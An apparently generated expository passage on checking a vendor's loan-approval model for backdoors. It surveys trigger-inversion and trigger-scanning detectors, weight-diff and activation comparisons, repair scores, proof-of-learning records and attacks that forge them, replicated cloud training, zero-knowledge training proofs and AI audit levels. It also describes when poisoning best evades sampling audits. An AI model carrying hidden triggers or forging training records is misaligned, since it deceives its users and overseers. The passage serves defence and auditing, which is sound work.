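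A layer with singular values of 4, 4 and 4 has a stable rank of 48/16, or 3. If further training doubled the layer's response in one direction, making the values 8, 4 and 4, the stable rank would fall to 96/64, or 1.5. Ordinary training can also cause such a fall, so the method needs labelled models to show which combinations of figures go with backdoors.

The results varied widely between tasks:

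| Round | AUC | Time to check all the models |
|---|---|---|
| Malware detection I | 0.99 | 10 minutes |
| Object detection in images | 0.75 | 34 hours |
| Reinforcement learning I | 0.99 | 10 minutes |
| Language processing | 0.95 | 50 minutes |
| Reinforcement learning II | 0.95 | 17 minutes |
| Malware detection II | 0.99 | 12 minutes |
| Malware detection III | 0.72 | 9 minutes |

Even where the AUC was high, the method was sometimes confidently wrong about individual models.

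Detection accuracy also fell when the team increased the model's size while keeping the dataset and type of trigger the same. In a large model, a backdoor can be spread over many small changes, none of which stands out. Larger models also produce more summary figures, so the classifier needs more labelled models to avoid overfitting. Reese and colleagues warn that models of different designs aren't strictly comparable, but other research also found worse detection in larger models. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites work on detecting altered fine-tuning add-ons in which the AUC fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 for models with 7 billion. The alarm thresholds also didn't carry over from one size to the other.

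To use weight analysis on the sorter, the lender would need many fine-tuned versions of the same base model, some with backdoors and some without. Nobody sells such a collection, and making one could cost more than the sorter.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's behaviour to the input that might set off a backdoor. Neural Cleanse, an early method for image classifiers that Reese and colleagues describe, does this for each possible output in turn. Suppose t is the output under examination and δ is a change added to every input x. The search looks for the δ that minimises

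average over inputs of L(model's output for x + δ, t) + λ · size of δ

L is the loss, which is small when the model gives the output t, and λ sets how strongly the search prefers small changes. The tester then compares the size of the change needed for each output. If one output needs a much smaller change than the others, the model may have a backdoor that leads to it.

The same reasoning applies to the sorter's three decisions. If the shortest phrase that turned most applications into refusals had 14 words, and the shortest for referrals had 12, a two-word phrase that turned most of them into approvals would be very suspicious.

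This was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew larger, though it needs much more computing power than weight analysis. It suits images best, because a search can adjust every pixel slightly and see whether the result improves, whereas text has no halfway point between two words. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) adds that the tester of a language model usually doesn't know what response the attacker wanted. Searching for the trigger and the response together tends not to settle on an answer. In a public contest that Khilar cites, gradient-based searches recovered only about 16 per cent of the triggers in language models, and the organisers said that picking random sentences did about as well.

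A method called BAIT avoids part of this problem by searching for the attacker's response instead of the trigger. It adds each token in the model's vocabulary to a set of ordinary prompts and examines the probabilities of what comes next. If a sequence follows with unusually high probability, BAIT reports it as a likely attacker's response. This could expose a strange fixed sentence, but it would probably help less with the sorter, because the response an attacker wants is "approve", which the sorter already gives every day.

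### Shortcuts nobody planted

A search can also find a trigger that nobody planted. If nearly all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a model may learn to recognise grass instead of cows. Reese and colleagues call such accidental shortcuts natural trojans, and found that an attacker can potentially exploit them like deliberate trojans.

The sorter could easily have such a shortcut. Suppose every borrower in the vendor's records who worked for a certain hospital had repaid their loan. The sorter might have learned to approve any application that names the hospital, whatever else it contains. Trigger inversion could find the name, but it couldn't show whether the vendor had planted the shortcut or had used too few examples. The lender would need to fix the shortcut either way, since applicants could exploit it, but the lender shouldn't accuse the vendor of sabotage on that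 evidence alone.

False alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI. A badly trained model may make the same mistake so regularly that the mistake looks like a backdoor. A sound model can also fail on an adversarial example, an input that somebody has adjusted to fool it. The evaluation team reduced these false alarms by making its models as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as it reasonably could, but the research teams still had to build filters for them. Commercial models don't necessarily get the same care, so detectors may raise more false alarms on them than in the trials.

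Detectors also transferred poorly between kinds of model. A technique that worked on image recognition often failed on language, and the teams needed a lot of work to adapt even the general approach. The final report calls traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for today's large language models, because the number of possible inputs is enormous and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

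### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Less than two weeks after the date on that report, Microsoft published "The Trigger in the Haystack", a scanner for language models. It relies partly on memorisation. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), the paper behind the scanner, found that models with backdoors tend to memorise the examples that created the backdoor, and that simple prompts can often make them repeat whole examples, including the trigger.

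Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains how the scanner uses this:

1. It gives the model only the special markers that normally frame a conversation, and collects what the model writes.
2. It picks out pieces of text that stand out in this material.
3. It tests these pieces as possible triggers and scores their effect on the model.
4. It returns a ranked list of likely triggers.

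Part of the score comes from the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input affects the next token. When a trigger is present, a model with a backdoor processes the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt. Another part comes from the entropy of the output, which measures how uncertain the next token is:

H = −sum over tokens of p · log₂ p

If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy H is 2 bits. If a trigger raises one of them to 97 per cent and leaves 1 per cent for each of the others, H falls to about 0.24 bits. The response to a request for a poem could continue in many ways, so a sudden fall in entropy is noticeable. This sign would be weaker with the sorter, because its answer to a clear-cut application is nearly certain even without a trigger.

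The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. Microsoft found that part of the phrase, or a corrupted version of it, often works too, and in some models a single token is enough.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors, according to Khilar, and AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* reports that it flagged none of 13 clean ones. The trials covered models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that it reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models with backdoors that made them write insecure code, which varies from one request to the next. The scanner also needs the model's files, so the lender couldn't use it on the hosted version. Microsoft recommends it as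 only one part of a wider defence.

An outside test in October 2026 found a larger gap in what the scanner can detect. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) ran the released scanner on 18 altered models that had no trigger phrase and instead misbehaved whenever they received a certain kind of task, such as writing a short verse. The scanner flagged none of them, because it works by reconstructing phrases and there were none to reconstruct.

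### When the model doesn't reveal its examples

The scanner also depends on the model repeating its training examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, September 2026) tested how often that happens, using a model that quotes Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whenever a user expresses an obsession with the series. Of 512 short texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one had anything to do with the hidden behaviour. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and nobody reading the 512 texts would have picked it out as a warning. The test covered only the scanner's premise, on a single model, and not the whole scanner.

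Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need the model to have memorised anything. It uses activations, the numbers that a model computes at each layer while it processes a prompt:

1. Take a public model that is presumably clean, preferably a close relative of the suspect.
2. Train it on several thousand ordinary prompts until its activations closely match the suspect's.
3. Give both models a new and varied set of prompts, and measure how much their activations still differ on each.
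4. Read the prompts with the largest differences.

The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the public model learns to imitate the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The two models therefore differ most on prompts that contain the trigger or something close to it.

The trial used 518 groups of ten prompts. To compare groups, the researchers calculated

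z = (group's average difference − average for ordinary prompts) / standard deviation for ordinary prompts

For the Voldemort model, ordinary prompts had an average score of 0.00168 and a standard deviation of 0.000382. Prompts about Harry Potter scored about 0.0040, for a z of about 6. Prompts expressing obsession with other fictional series had a z of 2.7. Neither group triggered the backdoor, but together they would give an auditor a good idea of what the trigger was. The method also ranked the one relevant text second among the 512. The texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers.

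The auditor still has to interpret the ranking. Every ranking has a top 5 per cent, about 26 groups here, even if the model has no hidden behaviour. For Alibaba's ordinary Qwen2.5 7B, the top group contained prompts about politically sensitive topics in China. The researchers say this shows that later training changed how the model handles those topics, but doesn't show that anyone meant to install censorship.

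The trial probably favoured the method somewhat, because the researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. It also covered only models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The method is less likely to work when the trigger is an arbitrary string, since no ordinary prompt resembles it. If the sorter approved every application with a certain ten-digit reference number, the lender would be unlikely to find that number with this method.

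### Comparing a model with its parent

If the lender has established that the sorter came from version 3.1 of the developer's model, it can examine just what fine-tuning changed. For each grid of weights, the change is

ΔW = W of the sorter − W of version 3.1

Khilar tries to read the trigger directly from these changes by measuring how strongly ΔW acts on each token in the vocabulary. A strong effect alone is weak evidence of a trigger, because fine-tuning a given base model tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the new data contains. The token rankings from two unrelated clean versions of one model had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculates a score for each token like the z above, but compares the token's result with its results in at least five clean fine-tuned versions of the same base.

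Suppose "the" has a result of 9.0 in the suspect model, while the clean versions average 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its score is 0.5. If "ledger" has a result of only 5.0, but the clean versions average 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, its score is 10 and it goes to the top of the list.

In one trial, where the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It identified a token from the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. But Khilar doesn't claim that it works on models much larger than a billion weights, and a supplier who knew the method could defeat it.

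*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared methods based on weights, activations and output probabilities on versions of one model with 4 billion weights. Each method produced lists of tokens that might describe what had changed. The best extracted the main directions of the change in weights (ΔW) and translated them into tokens. It put a word for the hidden behaviour among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. But the researchers knew which word to look for, while an auditor would have to recognise it in the list.

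They also trained a control for each backdoor, using the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections also appeared in the controls. One method ranked the trigger just as high in a control, where the phrase did nothing, so the ranking showed only that the phrase was in the training data. The lender should expect the same problem with a model fine-tuned on loan applications, where phrases such as "monthly instalment" may stand out because they are common. No single method worked against every attempt to evade it.

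Researchers can also compare the two models' activations directly. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, looked for patterns in the differences in a model with 360 million weights. The best pattern appeared only when the trigger was present, a precision of 100 per cent, but it caught only 25 per cent of the triggered samples. No pattern could have caught more in this test, because Kumar counted a pattern as present only in the top 5 per cent of 2,500 samples, or 125, while 500 samples contained the trigger.

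Sun and colleagues compare only the outputs of the suspect model and its parent, which suits backdoors tied to a task. Their method gives both models prompts from 141 kinds of task and finds the three on which their next-token probabilities differ most. It then collects full answers to those tasks and raises an alarm if a phrase appears in at least 60 per cent of the suspect's answers but never in the parent's. For example, it would flag a model that recommended the same debt-advice firm in 70 out of 100 letters to refused applicants if the parent never mentioned the firm. In trials on 216 altered models, the method detected hidden behaviour better when that behaviour appeared more reliably, and it raised few false alarms on clean models. Examining the models' inner workings didn't help the method locate the affected task any better.

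Most of these methods don't work without the parent:

| Method | What it needs | If the parent is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Khilar's token scores | Weights of the suspect, its parent and at least five clean relatives | It can't calculate the changes |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues' weight comparison | Weights of the suspect and its parent | It can't calculate the changes |
| Sun and colleagues' output comparison | Answers and token probabilities from both models | It has no normal answers for comparison |
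| Haselhorst and colleagues' activation matching | Inner workings of the suspect and a clean public model | It can use an unrelated model, with weaker results |

Haselhorst and colleagues repeated two of their tests on Qwen models, using a Llama model from Meta for comparison instead of the Qwen parent. The z for prompts containing the trigger fell from between 7 and 10 to between 3 and 4. That is still unusual, but the lists an auditor would read became much less useful. In one case, none of the ten highest-ranked groups was related to the backdoor.

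If the parent, version 3.1, already had a backdoor when the vendor downloaded it, the sorter may have it too, and comparing the two models could show no difference. The lender would then also have to examine version 3.1, using the scanner or a model from another developer.

### How many alarms are real

As with membership inference, most alarms will be false if what the detector looks for is rare enough. Nobody knows how rare backdoors are. Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 models on a download site have one, and that somebody scans them all with a tool that catches 36 out of every 41, or 88 per cent. It will correctly flag about nine. The number of false alarms depends on how often it flags a clean model:

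share of alarms that are real = s · b / (s · b + f · (1 − b))

Here s is the share of altered models that the detector catches, b is the share of all models that are altered, and f is the share of clean models that it wrongly flags.

| Clean models wrongly flagged | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 5% | 9 | 500 | 2% |
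| 20% | 9 | 1,998 | 0.4% |

Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models in the published test, but that is too few models to show which row applies to it. By the calculation the lender used for its own clean tests, the scanner's false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21 per cent. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent would require scanning about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

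If 1 per cent of models had backdoors, instead of 0.1 per cent, and the scanner wrongly flagged 1 per cent of clean ones, 47 per cent of alarms would be real. The lender should therefore base its own estimate partly on where the sorter came from. An alarm about a file from an anonymous uploader is more credible than the same alarm about a signed release from a well-known developer.

A second detector would help if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. If each had a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, about eight altered models and one clean one would be flagged by both, so nearly 90 per cent of the models flagged twice would be altered. But a natural trojan in a clean model could easily set off both detectors.

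An alarm is more useful when the detector identifies a possible trigger, because the lender can test it. The lender can add the phrase to 200 applications that the sorter has refused and run them again. If the sorter now approves 190 of them, the lender has found a serious fault, however rare backdoors are. If none of the decisions change, the alarm was probably false, although the phrase might work only in combination with something else.

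A scan with no alarm is harder to act on. In the example above, if the false-alarm rate is 1 per cent, a clean scan lowers the chance that a model has a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,000. But this holds only for backdoors like the 41 in the trial. The scanner caught none of the 18 backdoors that Sun and colleagues tested, so a clean result gives the lender almost no information about that kind.

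### Removing a backdoor after finding it

TrojAI's later rounds asked teams to repair models as well as examine them. NIST scored each repair by its fidelity:

fidelity = (reduction in how often the backdoor works / how often it worked before) × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

Suppose a trigger works 90 per cent of the time before the repair and 30 per cent after it, while the model's accuracy falls from 80 to 76 per cent. The fidelity is (60/90) × (76/80), or 0.63, where a perfect repair would score 1.

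The repairs to language models fell well short of that. In a snapshot of the results that Reese and colleagues reproduce, the backdoors still worked 66 per cent of the time after the highest-scoring team's repairs. Another team reduced this to about 41 per cent, but its models then scored only 25 per cent on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the score expected from guessing, compared with 58 per cent for the leading team's models. A false alarm can also do harm, because repairing a clean model can make it less accurate.

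The part of a model that reveals a trigger may not be the part that produces the behaviour. When Khilar took all the weights that had revealed a trigger and restored them to the parent model's values, the backdoor still worked 97 per cent of the time. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, found something similar in language models whose developers had built in harmless backdoors that switch answers from English to French or German. Some internal features recognised the triggers almost perfectly, but turning those features off rarely stopped the switch. Turning off features elsewhere in the model worked better for French, cutting the rate of switching by 79 percentage points in the best case.

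The lender could instead leave the sorter as it is and reject any application that contains the trigger, but partial or misspelt versions of the trigger might still work. If version 3.1 is clean and the fine-tuning introduced the backdoor, it would be more reliable for the vendor to discard the sorter and fine-tune version 3.1 again after somebody has checked the loan records.

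## Evidence only the supplier can give: training records and audits

If the vendor agrees to fine-tune version 3.1 again on loan records that an auditor has read, the lender will want evidence that the vendor used only those records. The lender can't get this evidence from the finished model, because different training histories can produce models that behave identically. But the vendor can record the training as it happens, then either let a trusted outsider check the record or use cryptography to prove facts about it without showing it to anyone.

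### Re-running parts of the training

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a simple record of this kind. They mainly wanted to help companies prove that they had trained a model themselves, for example after somebody stole it, but the same record can show how a model was trained. It works as follows:

1. During training, the vendor saves the weights at regular intervals. It also logs which loan records it used at each step, hashes of those records, and settings such as the step size η.
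2. An auditor picks some of the stretches between one set of saved weights and the next.
3. For each stretch, the auditor loads the earlier weights and repeats the training steps with the same records.
4. The auditor compares the result with the later weights that the vendor saved.

The auditor needs the loan records to repeat the training steps, so the vendor has to show them to the auditor, but it doesn't have to show them to the lender. The vendor should also hand over hashes of all the saved weights before the auditor chooses which stretches of training to repeat. Otherwise the vendor could wait for that choice and then fix only those parts of the record.

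Saving the weights takes a lot of storage. If the sorter has 8 billion weights of two bytes each, every save takes 16 gigabytes, and 1,000 saves take 16 terabytes. The vendor can save less often, but then each stretch of training between saves takes longer to repeat.

The auditor doesn't have to repeat the whole run. Suppose the vendor departed from its record in a fraction f of the stretches. As with a run of clean tests, k random picks all miss the deviation with probability (1 − f)ᵏ, so the auditor catches it with probability

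1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If the run has 1,000 stretches and the vendor used doctored loan records in 50 of them, f is 0.05. An auditor who checks 20 stretches has a 64 per cent chance of catching the vendor. Checking 60 raises the chance to 95 per cent and requires repeating only 6 per cent of the training.

Sampling is much less likely to catch a brief deviation. If the vendor doctored only one of 1,000 stretches, checking 60 would catch it about 6 per cent of the time, and the auditor would have to check 950 for a 95 per cent chance. One stretch might be enough for an attacker, because a few hundred poisoned examples could plant a simple backdoor in the 250-document experiments, and a stretch of 100 steps with 32 loan records each has room for 3,200. Further training on clean data tends to weaken a backdoor, so an attacker would do best to plant it near the end of training. The auditor should always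 repeat the last few stretches, then, and pick the others at random.

### Why honest runs don't match exactly

Even if the vendor has been honest, the auditor's weights will usually differ slightly from the saved ones. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. On a machine that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 101 after rounding. Graphics chips split long sums among many small processors, and the order of the additions can vary with the chip and its software. Each training step starts from the result of the last one, so small differences can grow.

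The auditor therefore accepts a stretch if

d(repeated weights, saved weights) < δ

where d is a measure of distance and δ is a tolerance. The tolerance has to be larger than the differences that hardware causes, and much smaller than the distance between two complete training runs with different random choices.

A forger can exploit that tolerance. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier attack that starts from a finished model and invents a series of saved weights leading up to it. No training produced these weights, but they are so close together that each stretch passes the check. The attack worked only with a loose tolerance. In one test, which let the weights differ by 10 per cent after 100 steps, an auditor could defeat it by checking shorter stretches. Fang and colleagues then found attacks that work across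 different settings and need a fraction of the computation.

They also found a weakness in how the original scheme chose which stretches to check. To save time, it checked those with the largest changes in the weights, on the assumption that forged records contain bigger jumps. A forger who knows this can arrange for the auditor to see only stretches that will pass. Random selection avoids this problem, but nobody knows how to set the tolerance so that it provably keeps forgers out. Fang and colleagues, who include several of the scheme's inventors, conclude that doing so would require a better theory of how training works.

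*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) instead removes the hardware differences. The trainer computes with more digits than needed and rounds the intermediate results. If one chip computes 0.12341 and another 0.12342, both round to 0.123. But 0.12349 and 0.12351 would round to different numbers, so the trainer also shares its rounding decisions and the auditor follows them. The method gave exactly the same weights on three types of Nvidia chip, so the auditor doesn't have to allow small differences that a forger could exploit. The largest model tested was GPT-2, with 117 million weights, which is far smaller than a typical language model in 2026.

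### Comparing several cloud providers

If the vendor rents computers from a cloud provider, that provider could insert a backdoor without the vendor's knowledge. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check for customers that have the data and the training instructions but not the computing power. The vendor could use this check, as could a lender that trains its own model.

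The customer divides the training into stretches and has one provider's server run all of them. For a few stretches chosen at random, the customer also sends the same job to servers at other providers and measures how differently each pair of returned models behaves. Models from honest servers should behave similarly because they come from the same job, while a server that also trained a backdoor into its model should return one that behaves differently. The customer finds the tightest cluster of distances and uses a statistical test to decide whether the main server belongs with it. The normal variation among the honest servers' models sets the tolerance, so the customer doesn't have to guess it in advance.

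The method assumes that some of the servers are honest and that the customer knows roughly how many. It also assumes that the dishonest servers don't collude and don't all use the same backdoor, since identical backdoors could form a tight cluster too.

If the customer repeats m stretches of s steps each and uses n servers in total, the extra cost is

m × s × (n − 1) training steps

In one of the trials, the full run had 45 stretches of 2,000 steps, or 90,000 in total. Running five of them on 12 servers instead of one would add 5 × 2,000 × 11, or 110,000 steps, which would more than double the computation, not counting the work of comparing the models. If a server could plant a lasting backdoor in a single step, checking five of the 45 stretches would catch it only 11 per cent of the time.

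Detection was very good in the stretches the customer did check. Jia and colleagues ran 15 trials, mostly with small image classifiers, each with eight honest servers and eight that inserted different backdoors. The method caught all 120 dishonest servers and wrongly accused one of the 120 honest ones. Attackers who knew how the method worked could fool a simple comparison of weights by training in smaller steps, but they couldn't fool the comparison of behaviour that the researchers recommend.

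The customer needs about six honest servers to keep accuracy above 95 per cent, so if half of the providers might be dishonest, it needs 12. Few vendors will have accounts with that many providers. The recommended comparison also works only for classifiers. It gave correct results for five servers fine-tuning a small language model to sort news articles, a task similar to sorting loan applications, but nobody had a suitable measure for models that write text.

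Agreement between servers shows only that they all ran the same job. If version 3.1 already had a backdoor, or the loan records were false, every honest server would reproduce the fault, and their closely matching results could falsely reassure the customer.

### Proving something without revealing it

All these checks require someone outside the vendor to handle the loan records. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting the vendor prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

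In a well-known example, a colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball, which look the same to him. A woman tells him that they have different colours. He puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, brings them out again and asks her whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and she would be right half the time. Her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be about one in a million, so 20 correct answers in a row convince him that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

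Proofs about computer programs use random questions in a similar way. The supplier rewrites each calculation as a claim that two polynomials are equal. Two different polynomials of degree d are equal at no more than d points. For example, x² + 1 and 3x − 1 are equal only when x is 1 or 2. So the verifier picks a random point from a large set of numbers and asks for the values there. In Liao, Wang and colleagues' *zkLoRA* (2025), the set has about 2²⁵⁴ members, so a false claim would pass this check with a probability of at most about d/2²⁵⁴, which is negligible.

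The supplier first has to publish a cryptographic commitment to its data and weights. The commitment fixes their values without revealing them, so the supplier can't change them to suit the verifier's question. The verifier doesn't have to be present, because the supplier can derive the random points from a hash of everything it has already committed to, and anyone can check the finished proof later.

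### How ZKAudit works

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built a system called ZKAudit that applies this to training. In the lender's case, it would work as follows:

1. The vendor publishes a commitment to each loan record.
2. It takes the order of the records from a public source of random numbers, because a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor just by choosing the order.
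3. It trains the model and produces a proof for each batch, covering the model's outputs, the gradients and the new weights.
4. It publishes the proofs and a commitment to the final weights.
5. Later, the lender sends a question in the form of a function F. The vendor computes F(data, weights) and returns the answer with a proof that it used the committed data and weights.

The lender could ask how many of the borrowers were self-employed, or whether any of the vendor's test records also appear in the training data. The lender could already ask both questions in writing, but a false answer would now fail the check. The vendor can refuse a question that would reveal too much, such as a request for the records themselves.

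ZKAudit does its arithmetic in whole numbers, so it gives the same result on any hardware. This lowers accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points on three image tasks. The vendor has to reveal the model's architecture, but not its weights.

The trials used image classifiers with up to about 3.5 million weights and a small model that recommends films. At the highest precision, proving one training step on a single image took 328 seconds, while checking the proof took about a hundredth of a second. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated that a supplier could prove a whole training run for as little as $282 and keep the model's accuracy within 1 per cent of that from ordinary training.

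The cost of answering later questions depends on how much of the data and training they involve. For the film recommender, checking whether the model had unfairly pushed an item down the rankings cost between $0.42 and $10.59, depending on the precision. Checking 1,020 training images for resemblance to a copyright holder's work cost $108. Finding out how the recommendations would have changed with different inputs or settings was the most expensive, at $8,456, because it required proving the training twice.

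### The largest models so far

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of work that combines the two fields, explains that training is much harder to prove than a single answer because it takes far more computation, each step depends on the last, and many of the choices are random. Kaizen, introduced in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), can prove a training run of any length, but the largest network in its trials had about 10 million weights, and each step took roughly 15 minutes to prove.

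Of the published methods for proving actual training steps, zkLoRA appears to cover the largest models, with up to 13 billion weights, but it handles only LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on to the model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is faster for models of the same size, but it proves only how well a finished model scores on a test, even though "PoT" stands for "proof of training".

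| System | What it proves | Largest model | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKAudit | Training steps | 3.5 million weights | Up to 328 seconds per image | 0.01 seconds |
| Kaizen | Training steps | 10 million weights | 882 seconds per step, plus 218 for the commitment | 0.13 seconds |
| zkLoRA | LoRA fine-tuning steps | 13 billion weights | Up to 249 seconds per step on one example, plus up to 554 for commitments | Under 4 seconds |
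| zkLLMPoT | A test score | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for a text of 512 tokens, plus about half an hour for a reusable commitment | Under 0.5 seconds |

The zkLLMPoT times are sums of separate measurements of the model's components, run on artificial numbers, so a complete proof might take longer.

At zkLoRA's slowest speed, a vendor with 30,000 loan records would need about 280 days on one chip to prove a single pass through them, one record at a time. The lender could check all the proofs in about 31 hours. The vendor could do less work by committing to the weights after every step and proving only the steps that an auditor picks at random. By the same formula as before, if 5 per cent of the steps deviated, 60 proofs would have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. Producing them would take about 13 hours, which would be manageable for a small vendor, but the audit would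 probably miss a single false step.

Proofs of the developer's original training are still some way off. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes a design that checks the arithmetic a chip performs instead of a whole-number version of it. They estimate that a proof of concept ready for use would take about 36 months from June 2026 and slow training by less than 10 per cent. The paper also lists 13 open problems that must be solved first, so the estimate is best read as a hope. Even if the estimate is right, the design will come too late for version 3.1, because it requires the developer to record commitments during training.

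Another proposal, *Training Witnesses* (2026), gives up some certainty to save computation. A small program runs alongside the training and hashes what happens, and the verifier checks the resulting record. The verifier has to trust that the trainer can't forge or modify that program, an engineering assumption rather than a mathematical one. Hardware attestation could play a similar role.

A proof of a test score may be useful to the lender sooner. In zkLLMPoT, the auditor chooses the measure, the supplier commits to the weights, and the auditor then reveals the test questions, so the supplier can't tune the model to them. The lender can already score the sorter's decisions by sending it applications, but the measure can also be the model's loss on a text, which hosted services often don't return. If the developer proved the loss on the public loan records in their published order and in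 several shuffled orders, the lender could run the shuffling test for contamination.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof covers the training that the supplier recorded, but the supplier may have done more. It could prove that it trained a model on the checked loan records, train it for another hour on records that favour one group of applicants, and deliver the second version. A lender with its own copy of the model can detect this by comparing it with the commitment to the final weights. If the model is hosted, the lender would need hardware attestation or a separate proof for every decision.

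The vendor could also train 20 versions with slightly different records and publish a proof only for the one with the best test score. That proof would be valid, but the score would partly reflect luck. Requiring the vendor to commit to its records and settings before training would help, although the vendor could still do private trial runs before committing.

A proof also doesn't cover what happened before the record begins. ZKAudit lets a supplier start from a public model, so the vendor's proof could start from version 3.1, with any faults that model already has. If a supplier starts from random weights instead, it should take the random numbers from a public source, which would block the random-number backdoors of 2022.

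Even a perfectly accurate record can describe training on bad data, and this is the most serious gap for the lender. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues name data poisoning as one of the two major limitations of their system. Honest mistakes cause the same problem: if a programmer forgot to convert one lender's definition of default, the commitments would cover the wrong labels, and the proofs would still confirm that the vendor trained on them correctly.

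Questions about the data can catch some of these problems, but only those somebody thinks to ask about. A function can count duplicate records or search for a phrase that appears mostly in approved applications, but it won't flag a default rate that looks too low for the year unless its author wrote it to check for that. Somebody who reads the records and talks to the people who prepared them might notice the low rate without planning to look for it.

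### AI Assurance Levels

Companies routinely let financial auditors see their confidential accounts and security testers see their networks. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose similar access for auditors of the companies that build the most capable AI models. The auditors would check a company's safety and security claims against non-public information, which could include the inner workings of its models, its training processes, its use of computing power, records of its decisions and interviews with its staff.

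Most outside assessments of AI now rely on public information and on products that anyone can use, according to the paper. When developers do share more, they can often influence the timing, the scope and what the assessor may publish. A reader who hears that a model has "passed an independent audit" therefore can't tell how much the auditor saw. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear:

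| Level | What the auditor has to go on | How much confidence it gives | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company about one system, in an audit of limited length | The conclusions depend heavily on the company's honesty | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, about the company as well as the system | The auditor relies less on the company's statements | Proposed as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
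| AAL-3 | A wider range of systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Higher, but the auditor can't rule out serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks that can withstand attempts to deceive the auditor | The auditor can rule out any deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

The company doesn't have to publish its secrets at any of these levels. It might let only part of the audit team read the most sensitive documents, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or have an AI system summarise material that no outsider may read.

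Brundage and colleagues designed the levels for frontier developers, which the lender's vendor isn't, but the lender can still use them to decide what to ask for. In an audit like AAL-1, the vendor would give the auditor its datasheet and answer questions about the sorter. The auditor would probably repeat the vendor's claim that all three lenders' records went through the same rule for defaults. In an audit closer to AAL-2, the auditor would open the files, apply the rule to a few hundred records and ask the programmer how he converted them. If he had skipped one file, the auditor would have a good chance of finding out.

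Such an auditor could also use the training record. The vendor doesn't need a zero-knowledge proof, because the auditor already has permission to see the loan records. The auditor can hash the files, repeat 60 stretches of the fine-tuning, and confirm that the final weights match the hash of the release that the lender received. This seems the most practical way for a small vendor to show how it trained its model, since it uses existing methods and costs little beyond computing time and the auditor's fee. A determined forger might still exploit the tolerance, but would have to deceive an auditor who had also read the files and questioned the staff.

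### Objections to audits

An auditor who depends on a company for fees has a reason to please it, and the company has a reason to pick a lenient auditor if it can choose. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms that make it harder for companies to shop around, and wait before moving between auditing jobs and jobs at the companies they audit. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could expect more work if the paper's proposal succeeded.

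The lender can reduce this conflict by choosing the auditor itself. The vendor presumably has other customers with the same questions. Ten lenders, for example, could share the fee, which would give the auditor a reason to satisfy them all. The vendor would still control access to its offices and files, so the contract should state what the auditor may see.

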